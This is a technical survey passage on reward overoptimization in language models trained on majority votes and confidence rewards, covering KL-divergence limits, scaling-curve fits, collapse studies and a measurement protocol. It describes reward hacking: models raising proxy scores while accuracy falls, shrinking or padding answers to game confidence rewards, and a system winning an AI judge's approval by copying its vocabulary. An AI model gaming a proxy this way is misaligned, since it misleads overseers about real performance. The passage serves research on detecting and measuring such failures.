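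KL divergence avoids some of these problems because it measures the change in the model directly. One estimates it by sampling responses from the optimized model and averaging the log of the ratio of each response's new probability to its old one. Gao and colleagues got consistent results with it within one method. For example, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

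But they warn against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods. Best-of-n stays near the starting model, and its KL divergence grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each step builds on the previous one, and without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may be unrelated to the reward. For example, a model could switch from "therefore" to "so" in every solution, which would add KL divergence without affecting either score.

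The fourth option is the gain in the proxy score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger proxy gain to match best-of-n's gold score, but it later reached a higher peak gold score.

When the proxy is the majority vote share, its gain has an upper limit. If the average share starts at 0.6, it can rise by at most 0.4, and accuracy might still change after the share reaches 1 if the most common answers change. Small groups of samples also inflate the measured share. A model that gives two answers equally often has a true vote share of 0.5, but with three samples per question the measured share averages 0.75. The number of samples per question should therefore be the same at every checkpoint.

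A sensible compromise is to record all of these, fit curves against KL divergence within a single method, and use proxy gain to compare methods.

### The limit on KL divergence

The KL divergence could keep growing in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but it has a maximum when a model only concentrates probability on answers it already prefers.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the usual best-of-n formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound on the true KL divergence. The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. The KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however many samples one draws, while the formula grows without limit.

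Majority votes have the same property. Let p be the probability that the starting model gives its most common answer to a question. If the most common answer never changes, He and colleagues show that the majority-vote reward pushes the model towards a simple limit. Responses with any other answer disappear, and the rest keep their relative probabilities. Those probabilities must again sum to 1, so each is multiplied by 1/p. The log of the ratio between new and old probability is then the same for every remaining response, and so is the average:

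maximum KL divergence = log(1/p) = −log p

A model that has moved only part of the way is below this maximum. If p is 0.7, as in the opening example, the maximum is 0.36 nats. If p is 0.3, it is 1.2 nats. On a multiple-choice question with four options, the most common answer has a probability of at least 1/4, so the maximum can't exceed log 4, or 1.39 nats. It would reach the 5.9 nats that the formula gives for best-of-1,000 only if the most common answer had an initial probability of about 0.3%. For a whole test set, the maximum is the average of −log p over its questions.

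Pure sharpening may therefore cover only the left end of the axis on which Gao and colleagues fitted their curves. The predicted peak could lie beyond any point the model can reach. Their reinforcement learning formula is also least reliable at the left end.

The limit also means that reinforcing an error can take less KL divergence than correcting it. Suppose 70% of samples give a wrong answer and 20% give the correct one. Moving all probability to the wrong answer takes −log 0.7, or 0.36 nats, while moving it all to the correct answer takes −log 0.2, or 1.61 nats. At equal KL divergence, a model trained on votes may therefore have moved further toward the wrong answer on such questions than a model trained on true labels has moved toward the correct one.

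A KL divergence well above the average of −log p shows that the model has done more than sharpen. It may have changed its most common answers, its wording, or the length of its solutions. A training run on true labels helps show how much of this change is normal.

### Possible shapes

Accuracy need not rise and then fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four shapes for selection against a fixed proxy:

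- the gold score rises throughout
- it rises and then falls
- it falls and then rises, which they call "reward grokking"
- it falls from the start

The point at which further optimization begins to hurt is called the hacking threshold. One experiment used 60,000 responses to a single prompt and a proxy that matched the gold score except at the top of the scale, where a higher proxy score meant a lower gold score. With few samples, best-of-n mostly picked responses from the region where the proxy was right, so the gold score rose. With more samples, it increasingly picked from the faulty region, and the gold score fell.

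Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the gold score has at most one turning point for methods such as best-of-n. As stated, the theorem covers any bounded, non-negative gold score, which is too general. Suppose a model's answers are correct when their proxy scores are below the median or between the 95th and 99.9th percentiles, and wrong otherwise. The accuracy of best-of-n is then 0.5^n + 0.999^n − 0.95^n. It falls from 55% with one sample to 24% with four, climbs to about 91% with 75, and drops to 37% with 1,000, so it has two turning points.

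The theorem guarantees a single turning point for best-of-n if accuracy changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That condition may often hold, but one would have to check. The theorem also assumes a fixed proxy, so it doesn't cover training on votes that change with the model.

The size of a proxy's error can matter less than where the error occurs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the gold score plus a constant. Its values are all wrong, but it ranks responses exactly as the gold score does, so best-of-n can't systematically lower the gold score. Group-relative training is also unaffected because it subtracts the group average, which removes the constant, so rewards of 1.3 and 0.3 have the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0.

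The gold score can also stay flat while the proxy rises. Wahi describes a case in which a revised prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects didn't change. This single before-and-after comparison can't show the shape of a full curve.

### Have the formulas been tried on consistency scores?

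As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a fit of either of Gao and colleagues' formulas to a consistency score, though two related fits come close.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts and used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the formula, so a good fit doesn't establish which formula is right.

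The nearest fit for a consistency score has a different form. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) modelled the accuracy of majority voting as a function of the number of votes. They call a question easy if unlimited votes would give the right answer and hard if they would give a wrong one. With n votes, their estimate of accuracy on an easy question is

1 − exp(−c₁n − c₂√n + c₃)

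and on a hard question it is the exponential term alone. The constants differ from question to question, and the average over all questions gives the curve.

This average can rise and then fall even though more votes help on every easy question and hurt on every hard one. For example, on a test with two options per question, a model might be right 85% of the time on 70% of the questions and 40% of the time on the other 30%. A single answer is then right 71.5% of the time overall. The majority of seven answers is right 77.8% of the time, because accuracy rises faster on the easy questions than it falls on the hard ones. Beyond seven votes, accuracy on the easy questions has little room to rise while accuracy on the hard ones keeps falling, so overall accuracy sinks towards 70%, slightly below that of a single answer.

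This curve levels off at the share of easy questions, while Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve falls indefinitely. Leveling off makes more sense for accuracy, which can't go below zero.

Chen and colleagues tested their formula with GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions. On 500 fact-checking claims, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of votes increased from 2 to 1,000. They fitted the formula to six vote counts between 2 and 100, and its predictions for 100 randomly drawn vote counts correlated closely with the measured accuracy. They tested only one real language model, which is now old, and only voting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Nobody seems to have fitted a similar curve for a model in training.

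### A measurement protocol

Researchers first need an audit set, a set of questions with trusted answers that is never used in training. They should keep the set, the prompt and the sampling settings the same throughout. He et al., for example, drew 32 answers per question with the same settings each time. If researchers use the audit set to decide when to stop, they need a second one to report the final accuracy, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

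The set also has to be large enough. With one answer to each of 500 questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. With 30 questions it is about 9 points, which is too large to locate a peak. Comparing answers to the same questions across checkpoints reduces the standard error of the change in accuracy. If 10 of 500 answers go from right to wrong and 4 go from wrong to right, the net loss is 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.7 points.

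Each checkpoint should come with the following records.

| Record | Needs trusted answers? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| All sampled answers and vote shares | No | Gives the proxy score and allows later rescoring |
| KL divergence and the starting model's average −log p | No | Separates sharpening from other changes |
| Entropy and response length | No | Helps to identify collapse |
| Held-out consistency checks | No | Shows whether agreement extends beyond the optimized score |
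| Accuracy on the audit set | Yes | Gives the gold score |
| Label accuracy and reward accuracy on training questions | Yes | Shows whether the reward itself is getting worse |

The last row requires correct answers to at least a sample of the training questions, and the optimizer must not see those answers. Held-out checks can be as simple as rephrasing questions, if training doesn't reward consistency under rephrasing.

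Checkpoints should be closer together early in the run. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments with weak KL constraints, most runs performed best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, so saving only the final model would have missed the peak.

Several runs with different random seeds show how much the peak moves by chance. Fitting each run separately is better than averaging them first. If one run peaks at step 300 and another at step 600, the averaged curve may have a broad hump that resembles neither run.

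A control run should use the same model, questions and settings but train on true labels. He et al. did this with their 1.7-billion-parameter model. If accuracy falls in both runs, something other than the consistency score is probably responsible, such as too high a learning rate. If it falls only in the run trained on votes, the difference in rewards is the likely cause. The two runs should be compared at equal numbers of steps as well as equal KL divergence, because correcting errors can take more KL divergence than reinforcing them.

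For selection, one can draw the largest number of samples once and calculate the average result over all smaller subsets, as Gao and colleagues did, instead of running a separate experiment at each n. Khalaf and colleagues use a similar shortcut to find the best n, but it requires a set of responses with both proxy and gold scores, so they still need an audit set.

The final step is to fit several curves to the low-pressure part of the data and compare how well they predict the rest. The candidates should include both of Gao and colleagues' formulas, applied to the change in accuracy since the start, and a curve that rises and levels off. For voting, they should also include Chen and colleagues' formula.

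Fitting only the early part of a curve can be very misleading. For example, the best-of-n formula with a = 1 and b = 0.25 and the reinforcement learning formula with a = 0.75 and b = 0.308 give identical gold scores at 1 nat and at 2.25 nats, and differ by only 0.04 standard deviations at 0.25 nats. Yet the first peaks at 4 nats and the second at about 17.6. A measurement at 9 nats would easily tell them apart, since their predictions there are 0.75 and 1.23.

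If none of the curves predicts the high-pressure data well, the measured peak is more useful than a fitted one. A report of the measured peak should include the range across seeds and the spacing between checkpoints, since the true peak may lie between two checkpoints.

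## What happens to accuracy when models are trained on their own agreement

The most detailed comparison of training on majority votes with training on true labels comes from He and colleagues. They trained one copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on majority votes and another on the answer key. Both copies used DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,400 mathematics problems, mostly from a website for competition training. Each step used 64 questions with eight sampled answers per question, so one pass through the problems took about 270 steps. They tested both copies on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

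At first, the copy trained on votes did at least as well as the copy trained on true labels. Later, its reward accuracy and test accuracy fell while its majority-vote reward kept rising. Only the reward differed between the two runs, so it is the likely cause of the decline.

### How far better settings delay the decline

He et al. then varied four training settings, one at a time, to check whether a bad choice had caused the decline. The number of updates per step mattered most. Normally, each step used all 64 questions for a single update. With a separate update for each question, the model collapsed within 20 steps. All the samples and votes in a step come from the model at the start of that step, so by the last of 64 updates, the model has already changed 63 times since they were produced.

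The number of samples per question also mattered. Runs with 32 samples collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the full pass. This comparison is fair at equal steps, but it doesn't show which group size is safer for a given number of answers, because a step with 16 samples per question uses twice as many answers as a step with eight. The eight-sample run had used about 139,000 answers by the end of the pass, fewer than the 225,000 that the 16-sample run could have used in 220 steps.

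A higher sampling temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random, kept training stable for longer but lowered the peak. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps and made training more erratic.

The model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or nearly four passes through the data, even when He and colleagues combined the most stable settings. They suggest that the decline reflects a fundamental limitation rather than an engineering problem. Their search supports this only for the four settings they tried, mostly on one small model.

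### Early parity in a larger model

Shafayat and colleagues compared training on votes with training on true labels in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with extra training on mathematics. They trained it on three sets of problems and averaged its accuracy over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. On two of the sets, the 12,000 training problems from MATH and 919 older AIME problems, training on votes reached the same best accuracy as training on labels, within statistical error.

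On DAPO, the two models improved at a similar rate at first. The vote-trained model peaked at about 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, while the label-trained model kept improving slowly. The vote-trained model's peak accuracy was about 75% of the label-trained model's final accuracy, but still roughly double the starting accuracy, as on the other two sets.

The model also collapsed on MATH when training continued for more than two passes, or about 1,500 steps at 16 questions per step. A researcher who had stopped after one pass would have concluded that training on votes worked as well as training on labels.

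Test accuracy on DAPO fell suddenly, at the same point that the majority-vote reward jumped and the KL divergence rose sharply. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question. Agreement on final answers can therefore be high even when the reasoning is very disordered, so a drop in text entropy is not a reliable sign of this failure.

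Both studies used 512 answers per step, which makes their step counts easier to compare. Shafayat and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 16 questions, and He and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 64 questions. But 400 to 600 steps is when accuracy peaked, and 1,000 steps is when a run with specially chosen settings collapsed, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that the smaller model was more robust.

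### Five rewards and three kinds of failure

He and colleagues also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on four confidence rewards, tuning the settings separately for each. Performance declined most slowly under majority voting and self-certainty, and neither led to collapse within one pass. The other three failed sooner and in different ways.

One of the rewards was the probability of the complete answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Every extra token multiplies this reward by a number below 1, so the model learned to write very short answers. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer scores 0.35 and a 100-token answer scores about 0.00003.

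The remaining two were entropy rewards. Token-level entropy covers every candidate for each token, while trajectory-level entropy uses only the probability of the token the model wrote. Both average over the answer, which removes the direct penalty on length but rewards padding, so the model learned to repeat itself. For example, if a 100-token answer has an average log-probability of −0.5, adding 100 repeated tokens that the model predicts with near certainty, at −0.01 each, raises the average to about −0.26.

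He and colleagues suggest that averaging would probably reduce the bias towards short answers, but results on code make this less certain. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. They tested four rewards that are averaged over the answer: self-certainty, both entropy rewards, and probability disparity, which is the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. The model's average answer still shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. With rewards from real test cases, answers were still about 5,300 tokens long. Repetition also increased, from 0.1% to between 1.7% and 3.0% on their measure.

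The starting models may explain why answer length changed so differently. The reasoning model's answers initially averaged 7,300 tokens, so it had a lot to cut. The first cuts may even have helped accuracy, because some answers were probably running out of space under the 8,192-token limit.

### Peaks and later scores on code

Jin and colleagues measured accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems. They did not test majority voting, which is hard to apply to code because two correct programs can look completely different. Accuracy peaked at 16.6% at step 30 with training on token-level entropy, and reached 15.1% at step 50 with trajectory-level entropy. With test cases, it improved steadily to 15.4% at step 100. Self-certainty did worst, with accuracy falling to 9.3% by step 200.

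These scores come from different steps, and the 16.6% is the highest point of a noisy curve, so it doesn't show that token-level entropy is a better reward than test cases. A fairer comparison is at step 80, where Jin and colleagues allowed every model 16,000 tokens per answer. The model trained with test cases got 17.9% right on a single attempt, compared with 14.7% for trajectory-level entropy and 14.0% for token-level entropy.

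The early gains did not carry over into later training either. Training first on a confidence reward and then on test cases brought no significant improvement over using test cases from the start. This weakens the case for confidence rewards as a first stage that needs no test cases, at least for code. The main runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether one would have prevented the drop in accuracy.

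### Conflicting results on self-certainty

He and colleagues found self-certainty to be one of the two most stable rewards, but in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, it collapsed in every combination of model and subject. The collapse took about 200 steps for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model.

Run length doesn't explain the conflict. He and colleagues compared their five rewards over a single pass, but that pass lasted about 270 steps, long enough for a collapse at step 200 to show. The main training settings don't explain it either, since both studies used the same learning rate, 64 questions per step, eight samples per question, a temperature of 1.0 and one update per step. The runs that collapsed even had a small KL penalty, which should have slowed the collapse, while He and colleagues' default runs had none.

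The models and the questions did differ. He and colleagues used a Qwen3 model, and in their majority-vote runs Qwen3 models stayed stable for longer than Qwen2.5 models. They also trained their model on each question at most once in that pass. The weak-supervision runs used 1,024 questions, so by step 200 the model had trained on each about 12 times. Those runs also limited answers to 2,048 tokens instead of 7,168, which could matter too. Training both models on both sets of questions would show which difference matters.

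When He and colleagues varied the number of samples per question, the model trained on self-certainty neither collapsed nor improved much. This stability is weak evidence that self-certainty is safe, because a reward that has little effect on a model will look stable in a short run. Jin and colleagues' result on code is another reason not to treat self-certainty as a safe choice.

### Small training sets

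The number of different training questions had a larger effect than most settings. He and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on majority votes for 600 steps of 32 questions each, using random subsets of DAPO with 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 questions. Accuracy stayed stable with 32 or 128 questions, but with 512 or more, the model always eventually increased its reward while losing accuracy. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, accuracy collapsed in every 512-question run and in none of the 32-question runs.

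In the same number of steps, the model trained on each of the 32 questions 600 times, but on most of the 16,384 questions only once. Repeating a few questions many times was therefore safer than training on a wide variety. On the 32-question set, the samples soon agreed almost completely, so training nearly stopped by itself. Training on a large set continues to include questions on which the samples still disagree, so it keeps changing the model.

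A second comparison by He and colleagues is weaker evidence. They trained for one pass on each of four datasets and saw a clear decline on the two largest, with about 40,000 and 56,000 problems, but not on those with 8,000 and 17,000. At 64 questions per step, one pass takes about 125 steps on the smallest dataset and 875 on the largest, so the decline on the larger datasets may be due only to longer training.

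When a test set is small, it is natural to train on its questions without their answers. When He and colleagues trained on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and levelled off, and it also improved on AIME 2024. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. By the end, their model gave the same answer on every attempt at nearly every problem, but accuracy remained high. The improvement over a majority vote from the untrained model was limited, but it was larger on the larger test sets.

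### Reading the KL values

He and colleagues attribute the stability of small question sets to how little the model changes during training. After 600 steps, they report a KL divergence of 0.057 for the 32-question set and about twice that for the 512-question set. These values are probably in different units from the 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000 in the reward-model experiments, so the two may not be directly comparable.

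The reported divergence of 0.057 nats is almost certainly an average per token, although their formula defines it for a complete answer. Raising the majority answer's vote share from p to nearly 1 takes a divergence of about −log p nats, so 0.057 nats per answer would mean that the share averaged about 94% before training. That is implausible for competition problems. In He and colleagues' separate runs on single problems, the majority answer started with a share of between 7% and 15%.

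Shafayat and colleagues report divergence as a per-token average, while Gao and colleagues' reward-model curves use the divergence of a complete response, so the values need converting before they can be compared. A divergence of 0.057 per token comes to about 28 nats for a 500-token answer and 57 for a 1,000-token answer. Even the stable 32-question run may therefore have moved a long way along the axis, rather than lying far to the left of the reward-model results. It also moved much further than pure sharpening requires, which suggests that the wording of its solutions changed as well as the answers.

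An exact conversion needs the average answer length at each checkpoint, and that length changes during training. Without these lengths, nobody can tell whether vote-trained and reward-model-trained models peak at similar KL divergences.

The units may also explain why the KL penalty had so little effect. If the penalty uses the same per-token average, a coefficient of 0.005 and a divergence of 0.11 give a penalty of about 0.0006, which is negligible when the reward is 0 or 1. He and colleagues' result is therefore weak evidence about a much stronger penalty, which might prevent the collapse but would probably also limit the early gains.

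### Gains from wrong votes

Training on a small set of questions can improve accuracy even when nearly all the labels are wrong. He et al. drew 64 samples per question from the untrained model and picked 32 questions where the most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. They then trained the model on majority votes as before. In the first steps, one or two of the 32 majority answers were right, and after 100 steps none were. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

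The improvement can't have come from learning correct answers to the training questions. The model may have learned something more general, such as how to finish a solution and present the answer in the required format, which helps whether or not the training answers are right. He and colleagues cite earlier work that also attributes the early gains from confidence rewards to format. An early rise in test accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the votes are mostly correct.

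*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* reports similar evidence from training models on deliberately wrong labels. For a chosen fraction of 2,048 questions, it replaced the correct label with the model's own most frequent wrong answer out of 96 samples, then kept the labels fixed throughout training. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Meta's Llama models got worse once half the labels were wrong. In mathematics, the Llama models earned almost the same training reward however many labels were wrong, which means they could fit wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

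### Which models benefit from majority votes

Among the ready-made models in the same study, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved when trained on majority votes, and it did so in both mathematics and science. Each run used 1,024 questions that the model had answered correctly in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts before training. This excluded questions it never got right, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still got worse at mathematics while its training reward rose. Qwen2.5-3B improved in science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. The stated run length is 496 updates, so at least some runs must have been longer.

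Different preparation changed the result for Llama, so specialization in mathematics is not the whole explanation. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems with written-out reasoning, then trained it on majority votes, and this time its accuracy improved. The gains were larger when they first trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help, even after the extra training on mathematical text.

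The researchers attribute this to how well a model's reasoning supports its answers before reinforcement learning begins. Their results fit this explanation, but another language model judged the quality of the reasoning, and the fine-tuning experiment tested only one 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematics.

He et al. also found large differences between models trained on the same DAPO problems. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a fine-tuned version improved at first and collapsed later. Qwen2.5-1.5B's reward accuracy fell to near zero by step 200. Another model from the same family, trained on the reasoning of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout.

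The larger models collapsed sooner. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model collapsed before the 1.7-billion-parameter one, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. Two pairs of small models are too few to establish a trend and are weak evidence about the much larger models that companies now deploy, but they are a reason not to assume that scale alone solves the problem.

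### Fixed votes and easier questions

If changing votes are part of the problem, keeping them constant should help. Shafayat and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on its own majority answers, collected once before training began. Training was much more stable than with votes updated along the way, and accuracy was comparable. Updating the votes brought little benefit in this experiment, even though an improving model should in principle produce better labels.

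The weak-supervision results support this. Qwen models tolerated fixed labels that were 70% wrong, yet Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed in science when its labels came from fresh majority votes. The two experiments used different numbers of questions, so the comparison isn't exact, but the share of wrong labels alone doesn't seem to explain the collapse.

One result from He and colleagues appears to contradict this. They drew eight samples for each of 1,024 questions, fixed the rewards by majority vote and made 1,024 updates without drawing new samples. The majority-vote reward reached 1.0, and accuracy on all three tests dropped to zero. Shafayat and colleagues also used fixed labels, but they kept drawing new answers from the current model to compare with those labels. Reusing old samples for so many updates can damage a model whatever the reward, so showing that the votes caused the drop would require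 a run with the same old samples and true labels.

Choosing easier questions also helped. Shafayat and colleagues kept the easiest third of DAPO and trained on fresh votes for three passes. Accuracy did not collapse, and it roughly matched that of models trained with labels on the full dataset. The three passes take about 1,090 steps, well beyond the 400 to 600 steps at which accuracy had peaked on the full set, so the improvement isn't just the result of a shorter run. The subset had about 5,800 questions, far more than the number at which He and colleagues' smaller model always collapsed, so keeping the question count low is not the only way to keep training stable.

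Choosing the questions by vote share worked as well as choosing them by true accuracy, and it needs no answer key. But this method depends on vote share predicting correctness in the starting model.

Stopping early is simpler but needs some trusted answers. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 questions, and stopped training when accuracy on those questions peaked. Accuracy on the three other tests was close to its best at that point, so the small held-out set was enough to avoid most of the loss for this model.

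### More votes without training

Chen and colleagues found evidence in GPT-3.5 that accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. A later test by He and colleagues used two Qwen2.5 mathematics models.

| Votes per question | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28.1% | 33.2% |
| 8 | 37.2% | 45.7% |
| 32 | 38.4% | 49.2% |
| 128 | 37.9% | 50.1% |
| 1,024 | 37.3% | 50.8% |

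The smaller model's accuracy peaks at 32 votes and then falls by 1.1 percentage points, while the larger model's is still rising slowly at 1,024 votes. Chen and colleagues' explanation would account for both curves if the smaller model has more questions on which a wrong answer leads by a narrow margin. A few extra votes settle the clear cases, but the close ones take hundreds more, and some of them settle on the wrong answer. A drop of 1.1 points could come from very few questions, so this is only weak confirmation.

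He and colleagues describe the test as AIME 2024, but the scores seem too high for it. With random tie-breaking, a vote between two samples has the same accuracy as a single answer, which would put the 7-billion-parameter model at 33.2% before training. Zuo and colleagues measured 12.9% for a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on AIME 2024. The figures may come from an easier benchmark, but that wouldn't change the shape of the curves.

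After training on its own votes, the smaller model got 48.9% of single answers right and the larger one 68.1%. Both scores are well above the untrained models' accuracy with 1,024 votes. Sharpening alone can't produce such gains, so some majority answers must have changed from wrong to right during training. The limit that He and colleagues derived for majority-vote training assumes that such changes don't happen.

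Training on a model's own votes can thus raise or lower accuracy more than voting can. Extra votes can lower accuracy only from its best score to the share of questions on which the majority answer is right, and that drop is small in these data. Training can raise accuracy above that share, but it can also destroy abilities the model had at the start.

### The published curves side by side

Labelled training did not decline in any comparison where researchers reported both curves, so longer training alone does not explain the collapses.

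| Study | Model | Score | Pressure axis | Peak | End point | Did labelled training decline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, full DAPO | Majority vote | Training steps | Early, level with labelled training or above it | Collapse near 1,000 steps with the most stable settings | No decline reported |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, 32 or 128 questions | Majority vote | Training steps | No clear peak | Stable at 600 steps | No labelled run reported |
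| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, full DAPO | Majority vote | Training steps | 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final labelled accuracy | Collapse | No, it kept improving |
| *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* | Qwen2.5-3B, science | Majority vote | Training steps | Before 500 steps | Collapse after 500 steps | No decline reported |
| *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics | Self-certainty | Training steps | Before about 200 steps | Collapse after about 200 steps | No decline reported |
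| Jin and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, code | Token-level entropy | Training steps | 16.6% at step 30 | 14.0% at step 80, with a longer answer limit | No, 15.4% at step 100 and 17.9% at step 80 with the longer limit |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-3.5, fact-checking | Majority vote | Number of votes | Between 2 and 1,000 votes | Below the peak at 1,000 votes | Not applicable |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Majority vote | Number of votes | 38.4% at 32 votes | 37.3% at 1,024 votes | Not applicable |
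| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Majority vote | Number of votes | None up to 1,024 votes | 50.8% at 1,024 votes | Not applicable |

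## Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Accuracy can rise and then fall even if the model never exploits the majority-vote reward. Sharpening concentrates the model's probability on the answers that were already most likely, which raises accuracy on questions where those answers are right and lowers it on the rest. Overall accuracy rises and then falls if the gains mostly come before the losses.

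### The arithmetic of sharpening

He and colleagues derived the effect of majority-vote training from a standard objective, the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the current model. Suppose a vote picks the majority answer, which fixes the reward, and training then maximizes the objective. The resulting model gives each response its old probability times exp(reward/β), divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

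With a majority-vote reward, this factor is e^(1/β) for responses that give the majority answer and 1 for all others. If the majority answer had probability p, its new probability is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, p/(1 − p). Each round multiplies the majority answer's odds by e^(1/β).

With β = 1, a majority answer that starts at a probability of 70% rises to 86.4%, 94.5% and then 97.9% over three rounds. Each later round multiplies the combined probability of all other answers by about e^(−1/β), or 0.37 here. The majority answer's probability therefore approaches 1, whether that answer is right or wrong.

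In practice, the optimizer takes one step per vote and covers only part of this distance. If each step covers a tenth of it, again with β = 1, the share of other answers eventually shrinks by about 6% per step instead of 63%, but it still goes to zero. With no KL penalty, as in He and colleagues' main runs, the best possible model would put all its probability on the majority answer after a single vote, so the process is gradual only because the steps are small.

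The theorem assumes that every step makes real progress and that the majority answer never changes. The second assumption is much stronger. He et al. argue that a vote with enough samples picks the model's most probable answer, and that rewarding this answer keeps it the most probable. They checked this by training on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, for 50 steps with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer never changed, and its share, which started between 7% and 15%, rose to at least 98.5%. The rise was slow at first. On one problem, the share was still 26% at step 15 but had reached 80% by step 20.

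Their ordinary runs, however, used eight samples per vote. An answer with a probability of 6.6%, the lowest starting share among the four problems, is missing from about 58% of groups of eight. In those groups, the reward goes to another answer. The check supports the theorem for very large votes but doesn't show that majorities stay the same in ordinary training.

He et al. extend the argument to other rewards that increase with the probability the model gives its own response, but they only sketch the proof. Self-certainty needs a separate argument because an improbable response can score as high as a probable one.

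### Training on one problem at a time

To find out whether training corrects errors or only reinforces existing preferences, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 random MATH-500 problems, for 100 passes with eight samples each. They tracked the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token. Two of the 25 greedy answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, training only strengthened the initial preference.

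These runs used a reward based on trajectory-level entropy, which favors responses made of probable tokens, so they test the majority-vote theorem only indirectly. The reward also helps explain the two corrections. On both problems, the highest-reward sample was usually right even though the greedy answer was wrong, so the correct answer already had an advantage. On the problem that went wrong, the highest-reward sample alternated between right and wrong.

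Greedy correctness also can't detect a change from one wrong answer to another, so the model may have switched answers on more than three problems.

### How a mixture of questions produces a peak

An invented example shows that sharpening can make accuracy rise and then fall without changing which answer leads on any question. On 40% of questions, the right answer leads with a probability of 0.6. On the other 60%, a wrong answer leads with 0.4 and the right answer has 0.3. Training multiplies the leading answer's odds by e^t on every question, where t measures how far sharpening has gone. Each full round in the derivation above adds 1/β to t.

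| t | Accuracy where the right answer leads | Accuracy where a wrong answer leads | Overall accuracy | Mean vote share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.420 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.178 | 0.428 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.917 | 0.084 | 0.418 | 0.87 |
| Infinity | 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 1 |

Accuracy peaks at about 0.429 when t is 0.75, then falls while the vote share keeps rising. This fits the definition of an overoptimization curve even though the model hasn't exploited anything.

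As with extra votes in Chen and colleagues' model, accuracy peaks because the two groups change at different speeds. At t = 0, sharpening raises accuracy in the first group at a rate of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and lowers it in the second at a rate of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Multiplying each rate by the size of its group gives a gain of 0.096 and a loss of 0.072, so overall accuracy rises. By t = 2, accuracy in the first group is close to its limit. The gain is now 0.030 and the loss 0.042, so overall accuracy falls.

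The shape of the curve depends on the proportions of the two groups. Accuracy falls from the start if the right answer leads on fewer than a third of the questions, and rises throughout if it leads on more than 53%. Between these values, accuracy rises and then falls, ending above its starting level only if the right answer leads on more than 43% of the questions.

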